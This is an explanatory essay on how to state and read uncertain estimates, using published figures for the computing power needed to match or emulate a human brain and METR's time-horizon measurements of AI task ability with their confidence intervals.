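# Ranges or single numbers: how to state estimates of brain simulation and AI capability, and what wide error bars imply

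## What it means to state an estimate as a number, a range or an argument

People need many quantities from neuroscience and artificial intelligence (AI) for planning that nobody can yet measure well. The best-known example is the computing power needed to do what a human brain does, for which published figures differ by many powers of ten. Researchers who test AI systems express a system's ability as the length of task it can complete, measured in human working time, and the error bars on that length can run from hours to months. Anyone who estimates such a quantity has to choose whether to state it as a single number, a range, a range with probabilities, or an argument in words.

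Take one question: how much computing power would do what a human brain does? Here are four answers to it.

- 10^15 FLOP/s (a measure of computing speed, explained below).
- 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
- 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and there is less than a 10% chance that the job needs more than 10^21.
- The brain had to fit inside a skull, run on little energy and grow from a genome of limited size, and evolution could never start the design afresh. An engineer without those constraints could probably do the same work with less computing than a copy of every neuron would take.

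All four statements go back to one investigation. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is a report to the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, for which Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. The range covers estimates that he finds plausible, built up from counts of neurons and their signals, and the statement with probabilities is his overall conclusion. Others tend to cite the result as the bare 10^15, which *GATE*, a 2025 model of the economics of AI automation, takes from him as a starting value. The argument in words draws on a list of evolutionary constraints in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a shorter account of the same work. He also gives an evolutionary argument for the opposite conclusion. Natural selection may have exploited every mechanism that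 speeds up information-processing, and in that case a simple model of the brain would leave out mechanisms that matter.

Someone who hears only "10^15" cannot tell whether the speaker would be surprised by 10^16 or only by 10^20. A range shows how far the answer might move, but not how confident the speaker is unless probabilities are attached. A verbal argument gives a direction and a reason but not a size.

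### FLOP/s and the logarithmic scale

FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, as some significant digits times a base raised to a power. FLOP/s measures only arithmetic speed. A machine also needs enough memory and must move data to the right place in time. Carlsmith assumes that both needs are met, so his figures do not show that any particular computer could match a brain.

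The range from 10^13 to 10^17 spans four orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so its top is 10,000 times its bottom. The bottom is about a tenth of the speed of one V100, a graphics chip that cost roughly $10,000. The top is about a quarter of the speed of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion (both at 2020 prices).

An ordinary linear scale cannot clearly show a range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations. On a ten-metre line running from zero to 10^17, 10^13 would sit one millimetre from the start. Writers on the subject therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. The step from 10^13 to 10^14 is as long as the step from 10^16 to 10^17, although the second adds a thousand times as many operations. The midpoint of the range on this scale is 10^15, whereas the ordinary average of the two ends is about 5 × 10^16, fifty times higher.

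"Plus or minus one order of magnitude" means ten times more or ten times less. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the physical limits of a civilisation's computing, uses 10^16 FLOP/s for one brain with that margin, a hundredfold range from 10^15 to 10^17. On a chart with a logarithmic axis, that range might be a bar two centimetres long, and a reader who has not looked at the axis could easily mistake it for a modest error.

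### Four kinds of range that share one symbol

The usual symbol for uncertainty is a bar with a mark at each end. Authors draw it for at least four different things.

A *credible interval* is a range that its author believes contains the true value with a stated probability. Carlsmith gives a one-sided version when he concludes, with more than 90% confidence, that the requirement is at or below 10^21 FLOP/s. He describes his probabilities as subjective levels of confidence, not frequencies. Statisticians can also compute credible intervals from data, but *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out that this requires additional assumptions about which values are plausible.

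A *confidence interval* sounds similar, but its percentage describes the procedure that produced the range. If researchers repeatedly drew new samples and computed a 95% confidence interval from each, 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. It doesn't follow that any one interval has a 95% chance of containing it. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a deliberately silly procedure that uses two independent observations from a continuous population. If the first observation is larger, the procedure reports a range covering every number; otherwise it reports an empty range. Half of these ranges contain the true average, so the procedure gives a valid 50% confidence interval, even though anyone who sees the result knows for certain whether it contains the average.

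The width of a confidence interval can also mislead. In another of their examples, a senior researcher randomly splits the data from 50 participants in half, keeps one half and gives the other to a student. The student's 95% interval is 52 ± 2 and the senior researcher's is 53 ± 4. The student argues that her own estimate is more precise and should get more weight. But the average of the complete data is 52.5, the same as the equally weighted average of the two estimates, and the student's narrower interval is no reason to move away from it.

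*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found misreadings of confidence intervals in every population that researchers had studied, including people with long experience. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* goes further. Its author thinks that once actual numbers have replaced the formula, as in a reported 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.9, the interval's meaning becomes impossible to describe.

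A *scenario spread* is the gap between results under different assumptions, with no probabilities attached. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the human brain between 8.6 × 10^16 and 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The low and high figures come from using the lowest and highest values of two inputs, the number of operations per neuron firing (1,000 to 10,000) and a neuron's maximum firing rate (1,000 to 2,000 times a second). The factor of 20 between the results shows how much the estimate depends on these inputs, but not how likely any of the results is. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is also mostly a scenario spread, since he attaches no probability to it and calls his choices of low and high "neither principled nor fully independent".

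A *bound* is a value that the quantity is argued to lie above or below. If a person walks through a two-metre doorway without stooping, we know they are shorter than two metres, but not by how much. Landauer's principle in physics gives a bound for the brain by setting the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Turning that into a ceiling on FLOP/s also requires assuming that one floating-point operation per erased bit is enough to reproduce what the brain does. Carlsmith finds this plausible, though he does not regard the method as conclusive.

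If a chart shows all four as the same bar, most readers will assume that the middle is the best guess, that the ends are unlikely and that the truth is rarely outside. An author can intend all of that with a credible interval. With a scenario spread, the middle may be nobody's best guess, and the truth may well be outside if the author varied too few inputs. A bound has only one end, so it has no middle.

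Published work does not always make clear what kind of range it is giving. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) forecasts how many AI systems with mind-like traits will exist by 2050, and writes that a "95% confidence interval" for the total would cover several orders of magnitude. The forecast does not come from a procedure that could be repeated on fresh samples, so the phrase can only sensibly mean a credible interval. *GATE* (2025) allows two orders of magnitude on either side of its central value for the computing needed to automate the hardest tasks, but attaches no probability to that margin, so anyone using the model cannot tell whether it is a 50% range or a 99% range.

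### Doubt about the inputs and doubt about the formula

Ranges also differ in which doubts they include. *Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about the values that go into a model, such as the number of synapses (the junctions between neurons), usually put at 10^14 to 10^15, or the average firing rate. Carlsmith considers a rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second most plausible but says it might be nearer 10. Estimates of even basic values can be badly wrong for a long time. Neuroscientists widely accepted that the brain has ten glial cells (non-neuronal cells) for every neuron, until better counts put the ratio at roughly one to one.

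*Model uncertainty* is doubt about whether the formula has the right structure. Carlsmith budgets operations for each signal that arrives at a synapse. If a faithful model instead has to update every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a signal arrives, the total starts at 10^17 to 10^18 operations per second, even at one operation per update. That is at or above the top of his range. Better measurements of firing rates would not help to choose between the two formulas.

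Parameter uncertainty is easier to express as a range than doubt about the formula, because the author only has to try other values for each input. Varying the inputs doesn't show how much the estimate would change under a different formula. For example, besides the calculation with two varying inputs, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* contains a second one based on the brain's storage capacity. It gives 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than three times the top of the range from the first.

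### Why nobody can simply measure the answer

A person's height is easy to estimate for several reasons, none of which applies to the brain estimate. Everyone agrees that height is the distance from the floor to the top of the head, standing, without shoes. The purpose of the estimate makes the required precision obvious. Anyone can check a guess of "between 1.70 and 1.80 metres" in a minute with a tape measure, and someone who makes a hundred such guesses soon finds out whether her ranges are too narrow.

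People do not agree on what to estimate. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge. Bricks can make a bridge, but the question has no answer until someone says what the bricks are for. He distinguishes four possible meanings of "equivalent to the brain": enough computing to perform the brain's tasks by any method, enough to perform them in a brain-like way, enough for a system that realistic training or engineering could produce, or some looser analogy with human-built computers. He estimates computing budgets big enough for the tasks, and explicitly declines to call any of them the brain's equivalent. *GATE* nevertheless cites him for the claim that the brain "does the equivalent of" 10^15 FLOP/s.

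Attempts to copy brains in software divide in a similar way. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which has to match them by reproducing the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary may imitate the writer's style very well, but when asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Two people can give very different figures without disagreeing about any fact if one has simulation in mind and the other emulation.

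Zanichelli and colleagues say it is unresolved which biological features a faithful emulation needs. Their candidates include glial cells, specific proteins and the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons. Experts deal with this gap by choosing a default. In Carlsmith's interviews, some started from simple models that had worked and asked for evidence that anything more was necessary. Others started from the brain's full complexity and wanted evidence that a simplification was safe. When the evidence is this thin, an expert's estimate depends heavily on which default they choose.

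More data may not settle the estimate. Carlsmith describes a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscientific methods to a simulated microprocessor, which they could observe and manipulate as much as they liked. The methods revealed interesting structure but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

Finally, there may never be a measurement to check the estimate against. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. In 2020, still no simulated worm behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, models could reproduce specific behaviours, but the field had no standard criteria for judging an emulation.

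Even a machine that did everything a brain does at 10^15 FLOP/s would prove only that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, not that it is necessary, because a better program might manage with less. A failure at 10^15 FLOP/s would prove little, since the software could be at fault. Carlsmith notes that it is generally easier to show that a given amount of compute is enough for a task than to show that the task requires that much.

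The form of an estimate matters more for brain simulation and AI capability than it does for height, where people can soon check a bad guess by measuring. Is a single number misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude? How wide should a range be? And what can anyone conclude from an honest range that is very wide?

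## What published estimates of the brain's computing power cover

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. He compared the retina's work with simple image-processing steps, for which programmers already knew the number of computer instructions required, and arrived at about 10^9 calculations per second. He then multiplied by 100,000 to cover the whole brain, which gave 10^14. His method required no knowledge of synapses or firing rates, but it assumed that the retina is typical of the brain and that the image-processing programs do everything the retina does.

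The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his estimates on the connections between neurons. In 1999 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. His 2005 estimate started from a similar figure, about 10^16 signals crossing synapses per second. He then allowed 1,000 calculations per signal, because signals can interact in complicated ways in the dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives them. The result, 10^19 calculations per second, was his upper bound for a simulation detailed enough to capture someone's personality.

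Kurzweil also scaled up from parts of the brain, as Moravec had. Researchers at the University of Texas had simulated a region of the cerebellum with 10,000 neurons, using about 10^8 calculations per second. That is 10^4 per neuron, or 10^15 for 10^11 neurons. He got 10^14 from work on how the auditory system locates sounds. His 2005 figures therefore run from 10^14 to 10^19. They are compatible because the low ones are for reproducing the function of brain regions, while the high one is for simulating what happens inside their neurons.

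Carlsmith lists nine connection-counting estimates, including Kurzweil's from 1999. They range from about 10^12 to 10^17, though some count bits and others count synaptic operations or calculations. Most of the variation comes from different assumptions about the number of synapses and the average firing rate. Nick Bostrom, for example, assumed in 1998 that signals cross each synapse 100 times a second, and got 10^17. With Carlsmith's preferred rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the result would be 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

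These nine estimates are close to each other, but they all use the same formula, so their agreement isn't strong evidence that they are right. If processing the signals that arrive at synapses doesn't account for most of the brain's computation, all nine are wrong.

### The 2008 roadmap, level by level

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives a separate estimate of the computing power needed to copy a brain at each of eight levels of detail. Each estimate is the number of things a model must update, multiplied by the operations per update and the updates per second. The paper followed a May 2007 workshop held by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

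| Level | What the model tracks | Things to update | Operations each | Updates per second | FLOP/s | Storage (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 | 50 |
| 4 | Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents within neurons | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
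| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| 9 | Where those complexes are in the cell | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 | 10^9 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

A compartment is a small piece of a neuron that the model treats as having a single voltage. Levels 1 and 2 (functional modules and connections between brain regions) and level 11 (quantum interactions) have question marks instead of FLOP/s estimates.

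The table's estimates of computing power span 28 orders of magnitude, and nearly half of that range lies between levels 9 and 10. Level 10 models individual molecules, so it has 10,000 times as many things to update as level 9. The shorter time step adds even more computation, because molecules move so fast that the model must update them 10^15 times a second, a billion times as often as at level 9. Storage doesn't depend on the update rate, so it grows by only about 13 orders of magnitude across the whole table.

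The figure for level 4 contains a slip. As Carlsmith noticed, the inputs multiply to 10^19, not 10^18. Sandberg and Bostrom call their inputs "quite debatable" and don't think exact values are necessary, because another order of magnitude delays affordable hardware by only about five years. (Sandberg built a fuller model of arrival dates in 2014.)

Second-hand accounts of the roadmap may give a different range. Zanichelli and colleagues quote it as 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, which stops at level 9 and so omits 13 orders of magnitude. Both ends of their storage range, 5 × 10^15 to 1.12 × 10^28 bits, appear in an appendix where Sandberg and Bostrom collect estimates from the literature. The top end looks like a mistake in the original. Its stated inputs are 10^11 neurons, 10^4 compartments per neuron and 14 bytes per compartment, which multiply to 1.12 × 10^17 bits. The printed figure is too high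 by a factor of 10^11, the number of neurons, so someone probably multiplied by that number twice.

A third version, 10^18 to 10^25, is the computing power needed for levels 4 to 6, which were the consensus when the organisers informally polled the workshop on how much detail an emulation needs. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9, but later ones could mostly run at levels 4 and 5 once researchers had learned what they could leave out. John Fiala, who had proposed the list of levels, thought capturing an individual brain would take at least level 4. He expected a full account of ion channels, protein changes and the randomness of synapses to take level 6 or deeper.

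The poll narrows the range from 28 orders of magnitude to 7, but it is weak evidence. Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects in who attended. The roadmap's acknowledgments list 13 participants, and four of them (Fiala, Robert Freitas, Eugene Leitl and Ralph Merkle) are also sources of figures in its appendix.

Sandberg and Bostrom assume that emulating a brain doesn't require simulating individual atoms. This depends on what physicists call *scale separation*, which means that small-scale events affect the larger scale only through a few summary quantities. Computers have this property, so an emulator can reproduce an old computer from its bits and logic operations without modelling the electric currents underneath. Nobody can predict the large swirls in a turbulent fluid without simulating the small ones, because turbulence lacks scale separation. Nobody has shown whether the brain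 is more like the computer or the fluid. Researchers have changed an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron, so small disturbances can sometimes grow enough to change behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no level separates cleanly from the ones below it.

### Carlsmith's factors and his other methods

Carlsmith budgets for the brain's tasks, not for a faithful copy, so his main approach, the "mechanistic method", models the brain's mechanisms only as closely as the tasks require. His range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s comes from three factors:

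- The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
- Each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second.
- To get from there to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, each arriving spike has to cost between 1 and 100 operations.

The low end is 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13, and the high end is 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17. Two of the four orders of magnitude between them come from the number of operations per spike, which can't be observed directly because it depends on how simple a model of a synapse can be. One operation is enough to add a fixed weight, a number for how strongly the synapse pushes the receiving neuron towards or away from firing. Real synapses produce a response that rises and fades, and they strengthen or weaken with use, so a model that includes these effects needs more operations.

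Neurons also communicate in ways that a count of spikes leaves out. They release chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue, pass current directly to their neighbours through channels called gap junctions, and may affect each other through electric fields. Glial cells may also contribute to the brain's tasks. Carlsmith considers reasons like these for a higher figure, but finds the reasons for a lower one stronger.

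Like Moravec, Carlsmith uses a "functional method", which starts with a part of the brain whose job an artificial system can already do and scales up that system's computing power to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives the method less weight because researchers are unsure what the visual cortex is doing, so they can't be sure that an image-recognition program does the same. The retina may also be unlike the rest of the brain. He takes results from the visual cortex as weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 isn't much too low. Some neural-network models of retinal cells give higher numbers, but he treats these as even weaker evidence.

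The "limit method" uses Landauer's principle to set a ceiling of about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that the brain's tasks require more FLOP/s than a bound of this kind allows, partly because several experts were confident in similar arguments. Level 6 of the roadmap would take 10^25 FLOP/s, more than a thousand times the bound. Both figures can be right, because Sandberg and Bostrom are estimating the requirements of a computer that tracks the brain's chemistry, which may use far more operations to describe a reaction than the reaction contributes to thinking.

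Carlsmith mentions only briefly a "communication method" used by AI Impacts, a research group. The group estimated how fast the brain passes messages along its connections, then multiplied that speed by the ratio of computing speed to message-passing speed in a few human-built computers. It got roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a result Carlsmith did not vet.

None of the four methods produces a calculated probability, so his overall conclusion about 10^15 and 10^21 FLOP/s is his judgement of all the evidence. In an appendix, he gives more specific probabilities for the type of brain model that best fits his mechanistic evidence. His median for running this type of model is about 10^15 FLOP/s, so he thinks the requirement is equally likely to be higher or lower. He doesn't give similar probabilities for the least computing power that could do the brain's tasks, because he would have to answer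 further questions first.

Carlsmith's figures are amounts of computing power that would suffice. The minimum could be much lower, because a design more efficient than the brain's might need less. Paul Christiano, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, gave him a reason to expect a smaller gap between his figures and the minimum. Christiano thought that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

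People who reuse the number can easily miss this distinction. Shiller takes 10^15 from Carlsmith as the amount *needed* to reproduce the brain's competence in a brain-like way, but Carlsmith concluded only that it is probably enough.

The estimates also leave out the computation needed for training. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^10 operations to classify one image, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many. A computer that could run a brain-like system might therefore be far too small to train one. Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors forecast uses Carlsmith's analysis to help estimate how much computation training would take.

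### Hardware estimates from 2025 and 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements for emulation "radically uncertain", mainly because nobody knows how much biological detail is necessary. They then calculate the requirements for two kinds of model that researchers already use.

The model that needs less computation uses *point neurons*, which have a single voltage and no internal structure. Incoming signals raise the voltage, which leaks away over time. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Each neuron takes as few as 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. The other model divides each neuron into five compartments and uses the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe how sodium and potassium ions flow through the cell's membrane. A neuron with just one such compartment can take from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per simulated millisecond.

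Estimates for simulating a mouse neuron range from 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and from 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. The two models differ much less in the resources they need than their equations suggest, probably because both must also process the neuron's synapses, which often take up most of those resources. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so simulating all of them would take around 0.1 petaFLOP/s (10^14 FLOP/s) and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single recent graphics chip can compute that fast but holds at most 288 gigabytes. With the same computation per neuron, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need about 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This is only a rough extrapolation, since human and mouse neurons may not have the same number of synapses.

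The computing requirement also depends on how the program updates the model. A time-based program updates every neuron and synapse at every step, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, as Carlsmith assumes in his budget. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that event-driven updating lowers the computing requirement by several orders of magnitude, even if the five-compartment neurons still update at every step. The reduction can be smaller in large, densely connected, highly active networks, where tracking all the events takes a lot of computation. With time-based updating, they think simulating a human brain would need a large computing cluster, though one within reach of the biggest AI companies.

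Both models omit glial cells and the chemicals that adjust the activity of many neurons at once. They also omit the long-term changes in synapses that store memories, so neither could learn anything lasting. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a realistic model of a neuron might need hundreds of compartments. The gap between their two models is not a reliable range for what an emulation needs, because both could be too simple.

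In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a simple model at human scale, with 86 billion spiking neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The sustained speed was 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. This falls inside Carlsmith's range, but it measures how fast the supercomputer worked, not how much computing power the brain requires. If a simulation takes a minute to get through one second of brain activity, keeping up with a living brain would need 60 times the speed. Running a model of the right size also doesn't show that it behaves like a brain. Feng and colleagues built theirs from magnetic resonance scans, which are far too coarse to show individual synapses.

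The run also shows that FLOP/s may be a poor guide to the machine someone would have to buy. The 18,432 nodes that Feng and colleagues used have a combined peak speed of about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so the simulation achieved roughly 1% of the peak. The network is inefficient at handling spikes, which are tiny messages sent between distant parts of the machine. Memory is also a constraint, so the program recomputes synapses when it needs them instead of storing them all.

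### Why the roadmap's spread is not an error bar

Carlsmith records two figures from Henry Markram, a neuroscientist known for detailed brain simulations, that differ by more than 11 orders of magnitude. A 2012 article cited Markram's estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation of the human brain. In a 2018 video, he estimated that a real-time molecular simulation would need about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. The two figures are for different simulations, so the gap between them does not measure his uncertainty about the first.

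The roadmap's figures from 10^15 to 10^43 differ for the same reason. Each row gives the computing power needed for a model at a different level. Even if Sandberg and Bostrom were exactly right about every row, the figures would still span 28 orders of magnitude. Better counts of synapses or proteins would make individual rows more precise without narrowing that span. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 10^29, falls between the figures for levels 8 and 9 and isn't anybody's best guess for anything.

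The least computing power a faithful emulation would need, however, is a single quantity, and it is uncertain in large part because we don't know which level of detail suffices. To turn the table into a credible interval, a forecaster has to say how likely each level is to be the coarsest that works. Suppose she gives 40% to level 4, 30% to level 5, 20% to level 6 and 10% to anything deeper. Using the roadmap's figures, her median is then 10^22 FLOP/s, and she is 90% sure that 10^25 is enough. Someone who puts 80% on level 4 gets a median of 10^18 from the same table. Sandberg and Bostrom don't supply such probabilities, and a poll of a small workshop is a poor substitute.

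People who agree on a level have much less left to disagree about. Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 and the roadmap's corrected 10^19 are both for level 4, and they differ by a factor of 500 because Sandberg and Bostrom assume ten times as many connections, five times as many updates per second and ten times as many operations per update. Neuroscientists can improve the estimate of connections by counting them. The other two numbers depend partly on whether the program has to update a synapse when no spike arrives, which researchers can test by running it both ways. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* fixes a single model as well as a level, and its main calculation gives a range of only a factor of 20.

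A level needs a more precise definition than its name. The roadmap's level 5 and the five-compartment model of Zanichelli and colleagues both divide neurons into compartments and track their voltages. But the roadmap has 10^15 compartments for 10^11 neurons, or 10,000 per neuron, which is 2,000 times as many as in the five-compartment model.

Authors sometimes present the spread between estimates at different levels of biological detail as if it were an error bar. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts a brain at 10^16 FLOP/s, give or take a factor of ten. It explains the range by saying that "how much computation does a brain do?" has no canonical answer, and that including the processing in dendrites, and then the slower chemical and glial processes, raises the figure by orders of magnitude. The range therefore covers several quantities, but a reader who sees 10^16 with a margin will assume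 it is one quantity measured imprecisely.

### How small animals could settle the level

Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a direct way to find out how much detail a brain simulation needs. Researchers would model a small nervous system in as much detail as they can, then simplify the model until its results noticeably change. If removing protein chemistry doesn't change the model's behavior, for example, they can leave it out.

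The comparison needs a rule for what counts as a noticeable change, because even the same animal doesn't respond identically twice. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested tolerating any error smaller than this natural variation. The ZAPBench benchmark already provides part of such a test. It gives a model ten seconds of recorded activity from over 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and scores how accurately the model predicts the next thirty seconds. Testing several models with different levels of detail this way could show where extra detail stops improving the predictions.

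Zanichelli and colleagues recommend a "detail-first" programme in the worm *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly. Scientists would record a single animal's neural activity, then map its connections and its molecules, so that the model and the test data come from the same individual. They would also switch particular neurons on and off, because a model can fit passive recordings well even if its mechanism is wrong.

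The evidence so far is mixed on whether models need to include the chemicals that adjust neurons' activity. Models in the field still mostly leave these chemicals out, yet models based on the fruit fly's wiring have correctly predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming work. But worm mutants that lack particular neuropeptides (small signalling proteins) have many behavioural defects, so a model with only wiring and electrical signals is unlikely to reproduce everything the worm does.

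For now, it would be hard to tell why a model failed. Researchers have recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at once, and zebrafish recordings are usually too slow to catch individual spikes. One analysis found that highly predictive models of the worm, learned purely from data, would need almost ten times as many recordings as exist. If a simple model fails, the cause may be missing biology or badly chosen parameters. Adding detail makes the second problem worse because it adds parameters.

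Carlsmith points out that findings in laboratory animals may not generalise to humans, and that the tasks researchers can give animals tend to be very simple. If level 4 were enough for a fly's grooming, it would be more plausible that level 4 is enough for a human brain, but a forecaster would still have to keep some probability on the deeper levels.

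## What error bars on measured AI capability include and leave out

Researchers can test an AI system by setting it a task and seeing whether it completes it, whereas nobody can yet check an estimate of the brain's computing power against a measurement. The best-known results from such tests come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR reports a system's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

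METR publishes 95% confidence intervals with its time horizons, but many evaluators give no interval. A 2026 review of fairness studies of AI hiring tools found that 21 of 28 reports of results gave only point estimates, which don't show whether a gap between two groups of applicants is bigger than chance would produce.

A published interval covers only the sources of doubt included in its calculation. METR's intervals cover *sampling error*, which arises because METR runs a limited number of tasks a limited number of times each. They leave out doubt about *modelling choices*, such as how to score an attempt or which curve to fit. They also leave out doubt about what the test measures, especially whether success on METR's tasks predicts success at ordinary work.

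### How METR gets a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, which takes eight hours, is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies.

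1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is an average taken on a logarithmic scale. For 21 tasks without a usable human time, researchers estimated the length.
2. The AI system attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a failure.
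3. The researchers fit a curve for the system's chance of success, p, on a task that takes people t hours: p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). They choose the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.
4. When t equals h, the formula gives p = 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon.
5. To get an interval, they draw a new set of task families (groups of similar tasks) at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed. They do the same for the tasks within each family and the attempts at each task, then refit the curve. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

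The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the system should succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Only the ratio of t to h matters, so the curve is in effect fitted against the logarithm of task length.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI system can manage, not how long the system can work on its own. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do.

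The interval from step 5 shows how much the horizon might have changed if METR had collected different tasks of the same general kind. METR (2026) did something close to this in January, when it released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and measured some older models again. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, just below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. GPT-5's 55% rise is large given that the two suites have 155 tasks in common, but the new estimate is well within the old interval of 68 to 281 minutes.

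The new suite also has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, which narrowed the intervals for strong models. The top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the point estimate. METR has human completion times for only 5 of those 31 tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. The calculation treats every length as exact, so adding tasks with estimated lengths narrows the interval even though those lengths remain uncertain.

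Intervals can make a comparison between two models look less certain than it is. GPT-5's new interval (117 to 480 minutes) overlaps heavily with that of Opus 4.5 (170 to 729 minutes). But both models attempted the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be unusually easy for their length, both horizons come out too high, and the models' order may not change. Kwa and colleagues were therefore more confident in the trend than in any single horizon. They found that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

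The trend also depends on the choice of tasks, though less strongly. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one. One of the researchers behind the method writes, in a January note on its limitations published by METR (2026), that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

### Why the interval widens at the edge of the task set

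To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs both tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. It had few of the latter for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, making it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. METR's estimate was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

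No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so more than half of the interval for Opus 4.6, measured in hours, comes from extending the curve past the longest task. Resampling makes the upper side especially wide. If a draw leaves out a few of the model's failures on long tasks, little data remains to pull the curve down, and the crossing point can increase by tens of hours. Leaving out successes on long tasks has less effect because many shorter tasks still constrain the curve.

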